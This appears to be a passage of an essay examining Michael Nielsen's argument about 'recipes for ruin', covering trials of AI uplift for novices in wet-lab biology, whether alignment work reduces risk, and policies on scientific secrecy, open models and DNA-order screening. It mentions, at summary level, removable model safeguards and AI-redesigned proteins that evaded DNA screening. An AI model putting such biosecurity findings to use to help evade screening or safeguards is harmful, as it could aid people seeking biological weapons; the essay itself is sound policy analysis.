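All of this work took place on paper or at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four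 people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is no significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This range includes no effect and even a slight reduction in success, but it makes a very large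 effect unlikely for these models and users.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations and notebooks from the trial, focusing on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) went on to succeed in the laboratory, compared with 21% of the original 56. Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. However, the 41% probably overstates how well the whole group would have done with good plans, since the people who got one may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

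In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their team's combined experience of about 60 years, not on a trial. However, participants in the 2025 trial had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. Someone planning an attack would have to do all of that and then produce something far more dangerous.

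Nobody knows how much AI would raise the risk of an attack if it helped novices do better in laboratory trials. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is a judgement, but it suggests that they saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

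### Wanting to use it

Nielsen agrees that most people don't want to destroy the world, but he points out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Most members knew nothing about the cult's weapons, and those who did expected to survive the apocalypse as an elect. Nielsen also worries that people who want power over others might acquire a terrible weapon to threaten them.

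A simple calculation, which is not Nielsen's, shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that each person with access to a recipe has a probability *p* of using it successfully in any year, and that *N* people have access. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Let *p* be one in 100 million:

| People with access | Chance of at least one use in a year |
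|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 10 million | about 9.5% |

If nothing changed for ten years, the cumulative risk with 10 million people would reach about 63%. Differences in how dangerous those people are matter little, because when individual probabilities are this small, the total risk depends almost entirely on their sum.

The assumption of independence matters more. People who want to cause a catastrophe may belong to the same cult or respond to the same war. If the same number of would-be attackers always acted together in groups of ten, there would be a tenth as many attacks, and the yearly risk would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. A failed attack might inspire imitators or lead to a crackdown, so each year's risk would also depend on what happened the year before. The value of *p* is invented, too. It covers ability as well as intention, so if only one attempt in 100 worked, a figure based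 on attempts alone would be about 100 times too high. The calculation can't establish how large the risk is, but it shows that a large group of people can be dangerous even if each of them is very unlikely to do harm.

### Does alignment work help?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and many do this work because they fear a rogue ASI. Nielsen argues that much of it speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, which helped start a very well-funded race towards ASI. In 2023 he was torn about whether people should do such work. By June 2025 he believed that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic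 had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he said he desperately hoped he was wrong.

Nielsen's claim that alignment doesn't remove the vulnerability is easier to establish than his claim that alignment work does more harm than good. An ASI that reliably obeys its user will help a user who wants a weapon, and one that refuses doesn't stop other systems from helping. In the 2026 talk, Nielsen compares aligning a single AI system to making matches "safe" for fire. Whether alignment work does more harm than good depends on how much later powerful AI would have arrived without that work and on what people would have done with the extra time. Nielsen doesn't estimate either.

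In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen responds to several objections, including from readers who thought he wanted to leave ASI unaligned. He replies that alignment is a subsidiary goal, like arm strength for a swimmer, who will get worse by training only that. Companies already pay for alignment work because it improves their products, so he thinks people choosing what to work on should usually choose something the market undersupplies, such as governance.

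Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that if a single ASI comes to dominate the world, alignment really is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that plenty of people will probably always be working on it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a field can have plenty of researchers and still fail to solve its problem. If one system controlled everything, that failure could be fatal even in a world with no other recipes for ruin.

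In the comments on a LessWrong copy of Nielsen's talk, one reader suggests aligning ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People foresaw the dangers of nuclear chain reactions and of mirror life (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules) before anyone had made either, so an ASI should be able to foresee such dangers too. This could work if everyone used the principle, but Nielsen argues that somebody won't. The same reader notes that AI systems in control of robots and infrastructure could destroy humanity without any special technology, a danger that alignment addresses directly. Another commenter reverses Nielsen's priorities, arguing that defensive technologies help only temporarily and that an aligned ASI would be the lasting solution.

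Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response is that institutions will adapt, as they did to the ozone hole, and that AI will help them. Governments could control laboratory equipment, companies could screen orders for genetic material, and the police could watch for attackers. He agrees that responding to problems as they appear has worked for thousands of inventions, but he worries that ASI could produce new threats much faster than societies can organise against them.

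Nielsen's comparison with fire supports both sides. Anyone can start a fire, and modern societies survive this without controlling every match, through building materials, alarms, regulations and fire services. These measures cost the United States about $273 billion in 2014, on top of $55 billion in losses. In the 2026 talk, Nielsen mentions two speculative biological equivalents. Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the biotechnology company Red Queen Bio, has suggested wearable devices that would detect threats and adjust the immune system in real time. Nielsen also cites an observation, which he thinks Carl Shulman made first, that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, so a society under serious biological threat might be able to afford to protect all its buildings.

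AI might help to design such defences quickly, but people would still have to build and install them. People developed fire protection over thousands of years, learning from many small fires. Natural outbreaks similarly give people some practice for engineered pandemics, but if a recipe destroyed civilisation on its first use, nobody could learn from the attack.

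## What the argument implies for publishing and sharing science

If a recipe for ruin could end civilisation the first time someone used it, nobody could correct the mistake of publishing one. That possibility conflicts with a principle Nielsen says he has always held dear, that science is good on balance and people should pursue it aggressively, restricting only its obviously harmful applications. On this view, a government may ban leaded petrol but not the basic research that made it possible.

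In November 2023 Nielsen wrote that he now doubted this principle. The following month he specified that he doubts "open, aggressive exploration of basic science" should continue forever. He thinks the old attitude made sense while even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but he leaves open what should replace it and when. A replacement would have to keep liberal values and most of the benefits of science without exposing humanity irreversibly to catastrophe. In 2026 Nielsen still says that nobody is anywhere near a full programme for making the world safe in this way. He hasn't proposed a general limit on scientific publishing.

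Getting from "recipes may exist" to "scientists should publish less" requires three more premises. People must be able to recognise a dangerous result before they publish it. Withholding it must delay its discovery by others long enough to matter. The secrecy must also do less harm than it prevents. Nielsen doesn't set the argument out like this, but several of his examples are relevant to it.

### Recognising the danger

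Nielsen points out that the breakthroughs in physics between 1901 and 1932 looked beneficial, although they contained the ideas behind nuclear weapons. A censor in 1910 would have had no reason to stop a paper on relativity. Even a censor who foresaw the bomb would have faced a terrible choice, because quantum mechanics also led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine.

Discoveries that are moderately worrying on their own can combine into something much worse, which Nielsen calls "scientific dysergy". His 2026 talk originally included an example about viruses that could cause pandemics. He cut it from the published text, even though all the material was public, because he saw no good reason to collect it in one place. That was a sensible decision, but a journal editor who sees one paper at a time can't make it. AI adds to the problem because a model can gather scattered facts for anyone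 who asks.

Even good reviewers would make many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one paper in 10,000 contains part of a recipe, and that reviewers catch 90% of those papers while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million papers, they would stop 90 dangerous ones and nearly 10,000 harmless ones, and would miss ten dangerous ones.

This suggests that reviewing all of science for danger would work badly. Reviewing a few narrow fields, where dangerous papers are much more common, could work better.

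### How long silence lasts

Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. McPhee published the remark in *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974). According to Nielsen, the remark prompted at least two people, John Aristotle Phillips and the physicist Peter Zimmerman, to develop plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen compares this to folk stories in which people summon a demon by saying its true name. He thinks something similar happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several power-hungry people to found what became the leading companies.

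Taylor kept the design to himself, but he revealed that a simple one existed, which told other people that it was worth looking for. His case therefore shows the risk of careless hints, but also the limits of secrecy, since two people came up with plausible designs without his details and might have done so without his hint. The main obstacle since then has been getting the fissile material.

Secrecy makes more sense when it only has to be temporary. Suppose an AI company found a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and kept its method secret while people switched to something safer. The United States already has newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. If the weakness didn't affect those, people would mostly need time to adopt them.

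This would be a close to ideal case for withholding, but withholding would still carry risks. Another developer with a similar model might find the same weakness before enough people had switched. A public warning would make people switch faster, but, like Taylor's hint, it would also reveal to that developer that there was something to find. And if the warning left out which algorithms were affected, outsiders couldn't tell which of their systems were vulnerable.

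Biologists have tried a compromise. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders couldn't reliably detect the redesigned versions. They worked with the software's makers on a fix, then published the study in *Science* but required researchers to apply for access to the sensitive data. The premises for restriction hold fairly well here, because the researchers were looking for a danger and recognised it, and legitimate users can still get the data. But the restriction may not delay misuse for long, because the design tools they used were open to everyone.

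In each of these cases someone already had the dangerous knowledge. With mirror bacteria, which might evade immune defences, scientists decided not to acquire it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) recommended that nobody create such organisms and that funders refuse to support attempts. Some of them had been working towards mirror life, and Nielsen notes that they publicly abandoned this work. Scientists discussed the question again at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025.

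The mirror-life scientists published their warning in detail. This was safer than Taylor's hint, probably because the danger was further off. The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a lot of money, so readers couldn't quickly use the warning to make one, but funders and other scientists could respond to it quickly. It would be reckless to be as open about a procedure that was one step from completion. It is also unclear whether everyone will keep to a voluntary decision for decades.

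### What secrecy costs

Publishing can help defenders more than attackers. When researchers disclose a software flaw, the maker can usually release a fix, and people in computer security have long argued for disclosure on these grounds. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that the same holds for AI research. In their analysis, the balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. Publishing a dominant recipe for ruin, which by definition is extremely hard to defend against, would help defenders very little. The case for openness is much stronger for most other research, including most research that could do some harm.

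Openness also lets outsiders correct people in authority. After the Castle Bravo test, the United States at first denied that the fallout had harmed the Marshall Islanders. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, published a paper that proved the denial wrong. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which Nielsen credits with helping to bring about the nuclear treaties. Those treaties, like the agreements that protected the ozone layer, depended on people in many countries understanding the danger. A government that kept the danger secret would find it hard to build support for such agreements.

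Secrecy also gives power to whoever keeps the secrets, and they may not deserve it. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. Nielsen uses the case to ask whether biodefence programmes do more good than harm. One case isn't enough to settle that, but it shows that limiting dangerous knowledge to trusted experts fails if one of them is the attacker.

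There are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, suggest controlled access to data and code for the small part of biology with serious potential for misuse. They also want people to assess the risks when a project begins. By the time a paper reaches a journal, it may already be online as a preprint, so refusing to publish it would achieve little. Preregistration, an existing open science practice in which researchers publicly describe a study before they carry it out, could help with early assessment.

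### Open AI models

Nielsen's view of open AI models has shifted, though less than it first appears. In September 2023, he accepted that open models might spread power more fairly in the short term and help with immediate problems of fairness and ethics. Over the longer term, he wrote, this argument "breaks down completely", because if the problem is that people have too much destructive power, giving that power to more people makes it worse.

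By December 2024, Nielsen had "come to weakly believe" that open models are probably a net gain for safety when companies and governments are also building closed ones. He explains in a footnote that open models let more people look for problems and show them to the public. His example is the guardrail study by Kevin Esvelt's group, which was possible only because Meta had published its model's weights. The same essay lists "Is open source AI a good idea or not?" as a possible future piece, so he evidently didn't regard the question as settled.

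The two positions are compatible if open models are safer now and more dangerous later. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so someone would have to recognise the first model that is too dangerous to release before releasing it. Recognising danger in advance is even harder with models because people keep finding new abilities in them after release.

In his 2026 talk, Nielsen neither repeats nor withdraws the view in the footnote. He does criticise the open release of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of genetic sequences, and writes that its protection against misuse "isn't a serious approach to safety". He objects to relying on a safeguard that anyone can remove, and someone who thinks open models are usually beneficial could agree.

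Nielsen has largely kept his belief that the ideas behind AI systems will spread whatever any one company does. In 2024 he argued that the spread of know-how matters more than whether a company publishes its weights. GPT-3 seemed huge and very expensive in 2020, but four years later many open models were far better. Researchers in San Francisco moved freely between the leading companies, helped by California's law on non-compete agreements. They also went to the same parties and often shared houses. He therefore expected a ban on open models to delay the spread, but probably not by much.

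If he is right, a ban on publishing weights would leave the more important channel open. Closing it would mean controlling where researchers work and whom they talk to, which is far more intrusive than asking a company to keep a file private. Nielsen noticed in 2024 that the companies were already becoming more secretive as competition grew. But companies that keep secrets to stay ahead of their rivals have no particular reason to prioritize hiding the most dangerous information.

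### Steering discovery

Nielsen's main alternative to suppressing individual findings is to influence which parts of science people explore. He thinks it is "likely easier to stop certain kinds of discovery systems than specific discoveries". He uses "discovery systems" to mean the institutions, norms and funding that steer people towards some discoveries and away from others. His example is a team that he says synthesised smallpox, although he appears to be thinking of horsepox, a related virus that Canadian researchers assembled from ordered DNA. Nielsen doubts that forbidding this one experiment would have made sense, because the methods were improving so fast that somebody would eventually have done it. An effective policy would have had to start much earlier, with decisions about which methods to develop.

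The decision on mirror bacteria is an example of this, because scientists gave up a whole direction of research long before anyone could complete it. Nielsen (2024) gives nuclear power as another example in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Public opposition didn't end nuclear power, but it plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. But one determined person may be enough to carry out a recipe for ruin, so a ban is useful mostly because it delays that.

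Stopping a whole branch of science also means losing whatever good it would have produced. People still have to recognise the danger, although a field may be easier to judge than a single paper.

A gentler approach is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. This could work even if every possible technology will be invented eventually, because a vaccine that arrives before a virus is much more useful than one that arrives afterwards.

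It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield may make a country more willing to attack first, and even vaccines could help an attacker, since an army could vaccinate its own side and then release a disease. Nielsen observes that Bostrom, in his original paper, recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Few people worried about AI would now call that cautious. Nielsen reaches no firm conclusion about whether the category of protective technologies is useful, and recommends that independent people from varied backgrounds keep reassessing what belongs in it.

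A single study often helps both defenders and attackers, which makes it hard to share defensive research and hold back the rest. Wittmann and colleagues improved DNA screening by finding ways around it. Esvelt has complained about well-meaning researchers who looked for animal viruses that might start pandemics, published the viruses' genomes and ranked them by threat. Such a list helps people prepare defences, but Nielsen warns that it could also be very valuable to attackers.

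### Provably beneficial surveillance

If dangerous knowledge is going to spread anyway, the remaining option is to stop people from using it. Bostrom suggests this might take policing so thorough that everyone wears a monitoring device, which he calls a "freedom tag", though he regards this as an extreme solution. Nielsen finds the proposal Orwellian but doesn't want to dismiss it without thought. He asks whether surveillance could prevent catastrophes while leaving people at least as free as they are today, a possibility he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical, that don't depend on trusting the people in charge, rather than with a proof like that of a theorem.

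Nielsen's most developed example is the screening of DNA orders. Researchers can send a sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. According to his 2024 account, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, make about 80% of this DNA. They voluntarily check their customers and compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens. They also keep records of every order for at least eight years and don't have to encrypt them, so the companies learn a great deal about their customers' research, and hackers could steal that information.

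Nielsen describes three ways in which cryptography could reduce these problems, some of which a project called SecureDNA has already built into a prototype:

- The customer's sequence stays encrypted during screening, so the screening service never learns what it is. The company that makes the DNA still has to see it.
- The records stay encrypted too. If a new pathogen appeared, an independent authority could supply a key, much as a judge issues a search warrant, and investigators could check whether anyone had ordered it.
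- The list of dangerous sequences remains secret, and trusted outsiders can update it without revealing what they have added.

A system like this would reduce the need for secrecy in science, because knowing a sequence is less dangerous if nobody will make it for you. Some secrecy would still be needed, since the list itself has to stay secret. The system would also have to keep up with attackers, and it would do nothing about suppliers who refuse to take part or people who build their own equipment. Nielsen accepts that screening will sometimes fail and wants other defences to back it up.

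The main objection is that surveillance threatens liberty. People who know what others are doing gain power over them, and governments from Stalin's to East Germany's have used that power to terrorise their citizens. Many people tell Nielsen that any surveillance thorough enough to work will end in totalitarianism. He replies that this can't apply to provably beneficial surveillance, because a system that led to totalitarianism wouldn't be beneficial. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such a system, or that a government would leave the safeguards in place once it had one. Nielsen still takes the danger seriously. He argues that without privacy there would have been no Copernicus or Galileo, and he calls this kind of surveillance "an idea of last resort". In 2026 he answered "Not with current understanding" when asked whether surveillance can protect people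 without relying on trusted authorities.

DNA screening is also an unusually easy case, because it covers one product that a fairly small number of companies sell and most people never order. A recipe for ruin that used common ingredients or ran on an ordinary computer would have no such bottleneck. To catch someone following it, the authorities might have to watch what everybody does at home, and encryption would then be protecting people from a far more intrusive system.
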